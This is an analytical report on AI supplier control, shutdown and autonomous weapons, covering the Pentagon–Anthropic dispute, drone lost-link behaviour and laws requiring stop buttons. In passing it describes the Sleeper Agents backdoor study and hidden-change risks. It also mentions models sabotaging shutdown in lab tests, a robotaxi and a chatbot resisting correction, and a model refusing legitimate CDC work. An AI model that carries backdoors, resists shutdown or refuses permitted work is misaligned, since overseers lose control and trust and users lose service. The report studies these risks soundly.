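| On a cloud company's servers | The cloud company, and sometimes the supplier | It can end the licence or stop sending new versions |
| On a classified network | The military and the contractors that run the network | It can offer a new version or decline to |
| Inside another company's product | That company, plus whoever hosts the model | It depends on the contract between the two companies |

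When a model is hosted outside its developer's systems, the ability to shut it off passes from the developer to the host. If any company could have stopped Claude inside Maven during a battle, it was more likely to be Palantir or a cloud provider than Anthropic.

A supplier that can't switch off a delivered copy can still let it go out of date. This does little harm in a week but more over a year, especially in cyber defence, where the other side may have newer models. In September, Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

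A supplier can also limit a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to resolve the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice. Still, the refusals were a partial outage for staff, and a confusing one because a model that refuses one question may answer the next.

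By the summer, the Pentagon's main remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before handing it over. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests wouldn't catch this. A reasonable explanation is that tests can miss a change that rarely shows up. If a hidden change affected one relevant prompt in 10,000, testers who tried 1,000 such prompts would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 30,000 prompts to reach 95 per cent.

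A change triggered by a particular date or phrase could still go undetected. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

But the same worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that the difference was its lack of trust in Anthropic. If hidden changes are the danger, replacing one company's model with another's removes little of it. Running two companies' models on the same task and comparing their answers would reduce it more, because the two companies are unlikely to have hidden the same change.

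### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so two courts heard the case. Lin ruled in California on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she decided that it did not apply to a company openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

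The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation. It said it did not want to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges heard arguments on 19 May. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

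National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. The judges said that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

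The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply chain risk", and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But Lin thought the government had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the majority in Washington thought it had acted because the company refused to accept the contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November.

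The Washington ruling could affect suppliers far beyond AI. National Law Review points out that an online service that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and that a developer that updates its software could "manipulate" the product. On this reading, either company might qualify as a risk because of ordinary powers. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike.

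The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, defends the broader view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. That is correct for planning purposes, because a headquarters that loses its software during an operation has the same problem whether the supplier acted out of malice, on principle or over an unpaid bill.

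A supplier's power to withdraw its service is less useful for choosing whom to exclude, because nearly every supplier of a hosted service has that power, possibly including the companies replacing Anthropic. A buyer could instead ask each supplier for a copy of the system to run on the buyer's own computers, and for enough notice before a withdrawal to replace the service.

### The phase-out and the replacements

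The six months ended on 27 August. Two weeks later, Michael told journalists that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, including all of the Maven and Palantir work, which had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran.

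Those people also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that the change happened "months ago". Maven's main functions may have moved early while some users or workflows kept the old model, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors and former officials who may have known only part of the system.

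Lauren Kahn, who helped run the experiments on automation bias described earlier, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but some of the 220 days were due to reluctance and legal uncertainty. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended. Lin's injunction that month gave them some reason to hope. No public record shows how much of the delay came from these causes and how much from the engineering work.

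The early effects were mostly inconvenience and slower work. One official told Military Times that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, instead of asking Claude. Developers lost Claude Code, a programming tool that many of them had used. Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so replacing the model also meant checking or rebuilding those. These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous and several unhappy with the order, and none of these people gave a figure for the effect on operations.

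In the same report, Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies software security to the government, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon said it had finished in a little over seven. The estimate may have been too high, or the replacements may have had a head start, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The department may also have shortened its checks, which would have reduced the delay but increased the risk.

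OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, took over much of the work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". In March a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered test results, and both could have been right at the time, because the models changed between March and September.

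Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems. The difference came more from the systems than from the models. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let this official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox, so restoring Claude to the platform would not have made work there as fast as it was at home.

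The phase-out was also an unusually easy way to lose a system. The old model kept working until the new ones were ready, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A sudden loss would have been much worse. One unnamed official, quoted earlier, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. If that is roughly right, a headquarters that processed 100 targets a day with a model would immediately drop to about 20 a day without it, until it had a substitute or many more staff. The Pentagon could test this estimate by comparing how long its teams took to process a target before, during and after the change.

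### A withdrawal from every user

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newer AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users, including people who had no part in the Pentagon dispute. It did so because of a government directive under export-control law, which restricts the technology that companies may provide to foreigners. The company restored the models in stages by 1 July.

A hospital or software company that reaches a model over the internet (the first row of the hosting table) has no copy to fall back on, so it loses the model as soon as the supplier stops providing it, whether because of a fault or a legal order. The Pentagon was in a stronger position in February because its copies of Claude kept running whatever happened between Anthropic and the government.

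Cybersecurity teams had particular reason to worry about losing these models. In April Anthropic had begun offering an earlier Mythos model for defensive security work, and agencies including NASA had reportedly started using it. A team that loses such a tool can still repair the flaws it has already found, but it finds new ones more slowly, while attackers can keep searching with other models. The same is true for operators of power grids and water systems if they use AI to look for weaknesses. These are predictions based on what the tools do, and they are not evidence that the withdrawal led to any attack.

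Such a team can reduce the risk by keeping an older model that it can run itself, even a much weaker one. It should also save the AI's findings outside the service, so that it doesn't lose its list of unrepaired flaws when it loses access to the model.

### Earlier cut-offs in wartime

Armed forces had already lost communications, intelligence and cloud storage services that they didn't control. This left them in much the same position as users who lost access to a language model.

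| Case | Who or what ended the service | Warning | Effect that is well established | Effect that is disputed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Elon Musk, according to Reuters | None reported | None that all sides accept | Whether an order from Musk disrupted a Ukrainian attack |
| Starlink worldwide, July 2025 | A software failure | None | Ukrainian units lost links for about two and a half hours | Any effect on ground or casualties |
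| US intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | The US government | Very little | About a week without much of the usual intelligence | Whether it hastened Ukraine's retreat from Kursk |
| Microsoft and an Israeli unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | About seven weeks after press reports | The unit lost some cloud and AI services | Any lasting effect on its work |

Ukrainian forces use Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to send drone video and direct artillery. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. According to its sources, at least 100 terminals stopped working, drone crews and artillery units lost their connections, and an attempt to surround Russian troops stalled. SpaceX suggested that the report was inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured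 the city of Kherson in November 2022, so if the cut-off disrupted the attack, it only delayed the advance.

People often confuse this with a separate dispute over Crimea. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this to say that coverage there had never been active and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. A commander can discover missing coverage like this in advance by checking a map or sending a test message, but needs a second means of communication in case the supplier withdraws coverage during an attack.

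On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs the core of its network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that service was down along the entire front and that some units had carried out missions without a video feed. Troops at the front would have had difficulty telling this fault from a deliberate cut-off.

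A force needs a fallback for an outage of a few hours whether or not it expects a supplier to cut it off. Much of that fallback would also serve on the first day of a deliberate withdrawal. After that the needs differ, because engineers are usually working to fix a fault, while a supplier that has cut off a customer on purpose may never restore the service.

The American pause in intelligence sharing is the closest of the four cases to losing an AI system that finds targets. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with Ukraine. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images it received through an American government programme. The United States resumed sharing on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

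During that week, Russian forces advanced quickly in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024. Some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause in intelligence sharing. The timing fits, but Russian drones had already been attacking the main supply road for weeks, and the Ukrainian position was getting worse before the pause. The pause probably made the defence harder, but we can't judge how much it mattered, or conclude that it decided the outcome, without knowing what Ukrainian units would have hit with the missing intelligence.

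Intelligence also loses its value faster than software. A model still works nearly as well a month after its supplier stops updating it, while an ally's satellite images may be too old after a week to show which vehicles are where. Maven depends on both, and a user who keeps a copy of the model but loses the sensor feeds has lost the part that is harder to replace.

Microsoft provides the clearest example of a technology company cutting off part of an army because of how the army used its product. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said its investigation had relied on its own business records and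 had not looked at the customer's data.

By then Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere, within days of the first article. An Israeli official said that the cut-off did not harm military capabilities. The claim is plausible, though an official has every reason to make it, because stored recordings are fairly easy to copy to another company's servers. An AI service that an army has built into its daily work takes longer to replace, since staff have to test the new model and rewrite whatever they built around the old one. Seven weeks' warning was apparently enough for Unit 8200 to save its data, while the Pentagon needed more than seven months to finish removing Claude.

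## Weapons that lose contact with their operators

The Ukrainian drone crews who lost their video when Starlink failed in July 2025 could still decide what to do next, but a drone that loses contact in flight can only follow its preset lost-link behaviour. If the drone is armed, that behaviour can determine who dies when the operator can no longer intervene.

### What a drone does when the signal stops

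A drone's computer usually treats the link as lost when no valid message has arrived for a set time. If that time is very short, a drone that passes behind a hill may abandon its mission. If it is 45 seconds, a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre with nobody in control. Once the computer treats the link as lost, the drone does one of six things.

| Behaviour | Failure it avoids | Failure it invites |
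|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The army loses the drone | The enemy follows it and finds the crew |
| Loiter and wait | A brief dropout ends the mission | The battery runs down, or the enemy shoots the drone down |
| Land | The drone crashes out of control | The enemy captures it, or civilians find a live warhead |
| Self-destruct | The enemy captures the drone | Debris hits people below, and a brief dropout destroys a working drone |
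| Continue to the chosen target | Jamming wastes the attack | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Search for a new target | The flight is wasted because the first target has moved | Software picks the wrong target with nobody watching |

Designers can combine responses to a lost link, for example by having a survey drone circle for a minute and then fly home. Flying home works less well for an attack drone, because a returning warhead endangers the crew. The drone also needs to navigate back, and an enemy who jams the control link often jams satellite navigation too. Many small attack drones cost only a few hundred dollars and are meant for a single flight, so an army gains little by getting one back and much more if it continues to its target.

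### Why jamming rewards autonomy

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a drone uses to receive commands. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a jammer beside the target is 500 metres from it. The jammer is 20 times closer, so it needs only 1/400 of the operator's transmitting power to match the operator's signal at the drone. The jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches, so a stop command is least likely to get through in the last few seconds of an attack, which may be when the operator first sees that the target is wrong.

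Operators can stay in contact with their drones in several ways, which preserves their ability to call off an attack. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone trainer about how the two sides keep adapting to each other's use of radio frequencies. Some crews steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, although the cable can snag and its length limits the drone's range. Russia has fitted Starlink terminals to some of its Molniya drones, cheap aircraft made of plywood and foam, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*, a Vietnamese news report.

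Onboard software counters jamming by letting a weapon operate without a link to its operator. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says computer vision can find the target again and take over steering after jamming cuts the link. Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This is one side's guess about its enemy's motives. Autonomy is also useful because it lets less skilled pilots hit their targets.

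### Terminal guidance after a person has chosen

The most established form of onboard autonomy in Ukraine is terminal guidance, in which software takes over for the final approach to a target that a pilot has chosen. As with a fire-and-forget missile, the pilot may not be able to change the target or call off the attack after that. The Pentagon's directive allows this but bars semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after they lose contact with their operators.

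The best available figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a crew needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from between five and ten. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and that one company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

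The gain is probably large, but interviews are a weak way to measure it because manufacturers have an interest in reporting high figures and crews may use guided drones on easier targets. CSIS cautions that precision is "not very high" when Ukrainian forces only expect a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of a target. A near miss may be good enough against a supply dump in a field, but not if the dump is beside a block of flats.

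Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government programme for military technology, later tested guidance modules from seven companies. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. It then had to hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, according to a Ukrainian report, РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*.

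That pass mark can't confirm a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent. A module that hits half the time would pass half of its trials, and one that hits 60 per cent of the time would pass about 65 per cent of them. If all seven modules had a 60 per cent hit rate, there would be nearly a one in four chance of six or more passing. The test also didn't measure whether the drones could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

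### The Ukrainian claim of June 2026

Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist article from June 2026, explains that the ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers had no communications link by design, and that the attack was a test about two years earlier. Homeland Security News Wire's account instead says the drones had lost their link, which sounds like the result of jamming.

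Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy in Britain. By his account, the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could watch or intervene during the attack, so crews later sent piloted drones to look, and concluded that the test had killed a few soldiers and destroyed a truck.

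Nobody has released video of the attack, wreckage or the software. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but didn't supervise the test himself. *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian article, adds that the drones were not Aero Center's and that the dead soldiers looked much like other victims of Ukrainian drones. That resemblance fits his account, but it would also fit an attack by ordinary piloted drones. The date is uncertain too, because he placed the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

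Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that still needs a person at that stage, according to *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian report. The technology existed, so the test may well have happened as he described, but the public evidence is his second-hand account.

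Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has since given a more authoritative account of other tests. He told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. No deaths have been reported from those attacks. The ban may exempt tests, or the government may already be applying it less strictly.

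### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told The New York Times that software had chosen the drone's final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence in a summary of the newspaper's investigation.

| Evidence | What it supports | Why it isn't conclusive |
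|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antenna for an operator | Nobody was steering them | A drone on a fixed route doesn't need an antenna either |
| A group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Nobody was watching their video | The public has only Ukrainian officials' word for it |
| Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | The drones could recognise objects | The same computer could be used only for navigation |
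| The memory held pictures of the terrain | The drones could navigate without satellites | A drone on a fixed route could use them too |
| The code listed types of target | Software could choose where to strike | Outsiders have only the investigators' description |

The code matters most because it bears directly on how the drone chose a target. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, also mentions the missing antenna, but that would not by itself prove that software chose the target. Reporters photographed two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its products. The reporters did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

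Other reports suggest that it was not the only such drone. Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, claimed three days before the strike that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in the region. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) describes interceptions in late June, though the account appears to come from the company that makes the interceptors. All of these sources are Ukrainian, and Russia's defence ministry had not commented by early July. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In the Polish report, she says this would be the case if the findings are confirmed.

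According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software was reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. On the way, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded there. So even if the investigators are right, the software didn't kill these people by mistaking them for a target. A pilot with working video might have avoided the building, or might have flown the drone into the tanks and killed more people.

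### Stop or carry on?

A weapon that stops when it loses its link gives every enemy with a jammer a way to disable it. A weapon that continues can't be called back. The earlier rule for stopping a system also fits this choice. Let *V* be the value of hitting the intended target, *H* the harm if the attack goes ahead when the operator would have called it off, and *c* the chance that something has happened to make the operator want to do so. If stopping is worth zero, the rule becomes:

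Continue if *c* < *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a successful one is good, the drone should continue only when *c* is below about 5 per cent. The frequency of jamming doesn't appear in the formula, because the drone faces this choice only after it has lost its link. But an enemy who learns that a drone always stops when it loses its link has more reason to jam it.

The longer a drone is out of contact, the more likely it is that circumstances at the target have changed. Suppose something that would make the operator call off the attack, such as a bus pulling up, happens on average once every ten minutes. The chance that it has happened reaches 5 per cent after about 30 seconds. CSIS reports that better software has extended the typical range for recognising targets from 300 metres to about a kilometre. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres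 in 14 seconds and a kilometre in 45 seconds. With these invented odds, a drone that lost contact just after locking on should continue from 300 metres but not from a kilometre.

Whether a drone should continue its attack after losing contact also depends on what it is attacking. Ukrainian interceptors can chase a Russian attack drone by themselves after an operator has locked on to it. Few civilians are in the air over a war zone, and breaking off lets the attack drone through, so continuing is usually the better choice.

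### Limits set before launch

Armed forces can limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates and what it may attack. These limits keep working when the weapon loses contact with its operators, but each has a weakness.

A time limit is the most dependable option because a clock needs no outside signal. On its own, it still lets a drone travel far, since a Molniya at full speed can fly about 27 kilometres in 20 minutes. When time runs out, the drone is still carrying its warhead, so it again has to land or self-destruct. Mines that deactivate themselves have a similar problem because the explosive remains.

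An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. The expert quoted by UNN warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could lead a drone to threaten friendly troops or civilians. Suppose a drone may attack within two kilometres of a point, but its position estimate can be wrong by 500 metres. To guarantee that its attacks stay inside the boundary, it has to exclude targets in the outer 500 metres, which leaves 56 per cent of the area.

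How well a limit on target type protects civilians depends on what else is nearby. Suppose software recognises 95 per cent of military lorries and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones. On a front-line road with 20 military lorries and one civilian lorry, about one identification in 950 would be wrong. In a town with two military lorries and 100 civilian ones, more than half would be wrong. A target limit is therefore much safer when the weapon is also confined to an area with few civilians. Even there, software that looks for people may not recognise that a soldier is surrendering.

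In Zaporizhzhia, people had apparently set both the area and the type of target, but they chose fuel tanks in a city. Such limits can help a commander who wants to avoid killing civilians, but they don't restrain one who is willing to attack a petrol station or prevent a drone from crashing into a building on the way.

Homeland Security News Wire argues that weapons that keep learning after deployment need limits on where and when they operate, continuous monitoring and a reliable way to deactivate them. Monitoring and remote deactivation both need a communications link, so jamming can leave only the limits set before launch. For a weapon that keeps learning, even a limit on its targets may be unreliable, because what the software recognises as a lorry could change during the mission.

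Defenders can also exploit the software's reliance on its camera. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. That may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise them still has a warhead, and what it does next depends on its pre-launch instructions.

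## What the law requires and how often harmful AI is stopped

Limits that a commander sets before launch depend on the commander's intentions, as the attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station showed. Laws can impose limits on the commander, and some also require that a person be able to stop a running system. That requirement matters most if people now fail to stop harmful AI because they lack the means or the authority.

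### How often people stopped harmful AI

Perez, who compared AI agents with escalators, refineries and railways, also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. From 1,400 incidents, he excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on each incident and recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. When their answers differed, Perez either decided himself or applied rules he had registered beforehand.

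Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80 per cent. Companies withdrew their own product in 76 of the other 241, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a "kill switch", stopped it in only 32.

Some institutions have stopped harmful AI quickly. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts. A ship under missile attack would need to disable a harmful system much faster.

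In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified them as lacking either the authority to make anyone stop or the technical means.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational, such as fake images | 236 | 50 |
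| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The technical means to stop the system were missing in about 80 per cent of cases of physical harm and in 30 of the 35 cases that involved agentic systems. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agentic. A new law that lets an official order a stop would do little for these systems unless it also required somebody to build a working control.

Few of these cases resemble a military crisis, although Perez gives no count of military incidents. Of the 51 physical cases without technical means, 18 involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, and 24 involved vehicles or robots. Missile defence systems appear only among the remaining nine, alongside navigation apps.

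The 80 per cent figure also doesn't mean that four in five dangerous systems kept running. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over. Many accidents end before anyone could interrupt them, and a stop that prevents harm may never be recorded in the database, a bias that naval inquiries share.

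The coding is uncertain too. For 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible for only 60 per cent. Corrected for chance, those agreement scores are 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that authority is usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Under it, fake images and similar AI content on platforms automatically count as a legal gap, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either. Perez tested the rule's effect by reversing 78 cases he had settled under it, which lowered the share of gaps in authority from 80 per cent to 77 or 68, depending on where those cases went. But the models had also applied the rule, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases coded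 as gaps in authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, authority would be missing in only 41 per cent of the 632 cases. The result for physical harm depends less on the rule because most of this content falls into the other three groups.

For emergency services, the most important limitation is that the database records harm done by AI, while nobody keeps a similar record of harm from switching AI off. A caller who waits too long because a dispatcher shut down a properly working AI system would probably never appear in the database. The study is therefore good evidence that people seldom interrupt harmful AI, but it can't show whether they should stop AI systems more often.

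The incident data provide a useful check on laboratory tests in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. But agentic systems made up only about a tenth of the incidents, so the number may be small partly because these systems are new.

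### Seven binding rules in forty texts

Perez also read forty laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the EU AI Act, one Californian law, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law deal with stopping an AI system in operation. Of the other four, the Californian law requires a company to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the company's system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

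Governments can stop AI in more ways than the seven Perez counted. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and some of these laws grant strong powers. Texas, for instance, can suspend a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe. Governments can also use laws written for another purpose, as the United States did when its export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

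None of the forty is a military text. The table adds the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and three proposals: California's vetoed SB 1047, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and an amendment to a British cyber security bill.

| Text | Who may stop the system | On what evidence | What must keep running | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | Trained operators | Their own judgement | Not specified | Trained operators |
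| EU AI Act | Staff who oversee it; the organisation using it | Reason to think it presents a risk | Not specified; a backup is optional | Not specified |
| Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | Usually a serious incident | Not specified | Not specified |
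| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions it sets in advance | Developer must consider harm to critical infrastructure | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The homeland security secretary, by order | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary must consider backups when writing the rules | Not specified |
| British amendment (proposed) | A government minister | A catastrophic risk | Not reported | Data centres, after safety measures |

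The last two columns have the fewest entries. Lawmakers have mostly treated stopping an AI system as solving the problem, but stopping one that a dispatch room or an air defence battery relies on often creates another.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attack, a description that fits Phalanx. This exemption reflects the risk that requiring approval for every shot could leave a crew defenceless.

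The ban on selecting new targets after losing contact applies to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers and commanders decide what else these weapons do when contact is lost.

Autonomous weapons choose their own targets, so they need a different kind of limit. The directive requires them to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, it must end the attack. This limit doesn't require a weapon to stop if a bus pulls up beside the target while the weapon is still within its permitted time and area.

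The directive also applies the Pentagon's principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. All these provisions come from the January 2023 version, which the Pentagon was due to update by early September 2026.

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to let its human overseer interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". The Act's high-risk list includes software that classifies emergency calls, decides which police, fire or ambulance crews to send first, or triages emergency patients. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the requirement would cover a city's ambulance dispatch software but not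 Maven.

The high-risk duties don't yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, including dispatch and triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

When the Act's requirements do apply, a dispatch centre may struggle to work out what a safe state is, because the Act doesn't define one. A blank screen would endanger people waiting for an ambulance, even if the software itself had stopped safely. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as ways a developer "may" make a system robust.

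Article 26 could make this worse. An organisation that has reason to think a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use "without undue delay" and tell the supplier and the authorities. In the earlier calculation for a heavily dependent organisation, stopping made sense only once the chance of a fault passed 73 per cent, and "reason to think" could be a far lower threshold. A centre that followed the rule literally on New Year's Eve might switch to paper at its busiest hour because of a modest doubt. The word "undue" allows some delay, and a regulator could reasonably accept a short one while staff got the cards ready and called in colleagues. It would be better to state this in guidance beforehand than to leave a shift supervisor to guess.

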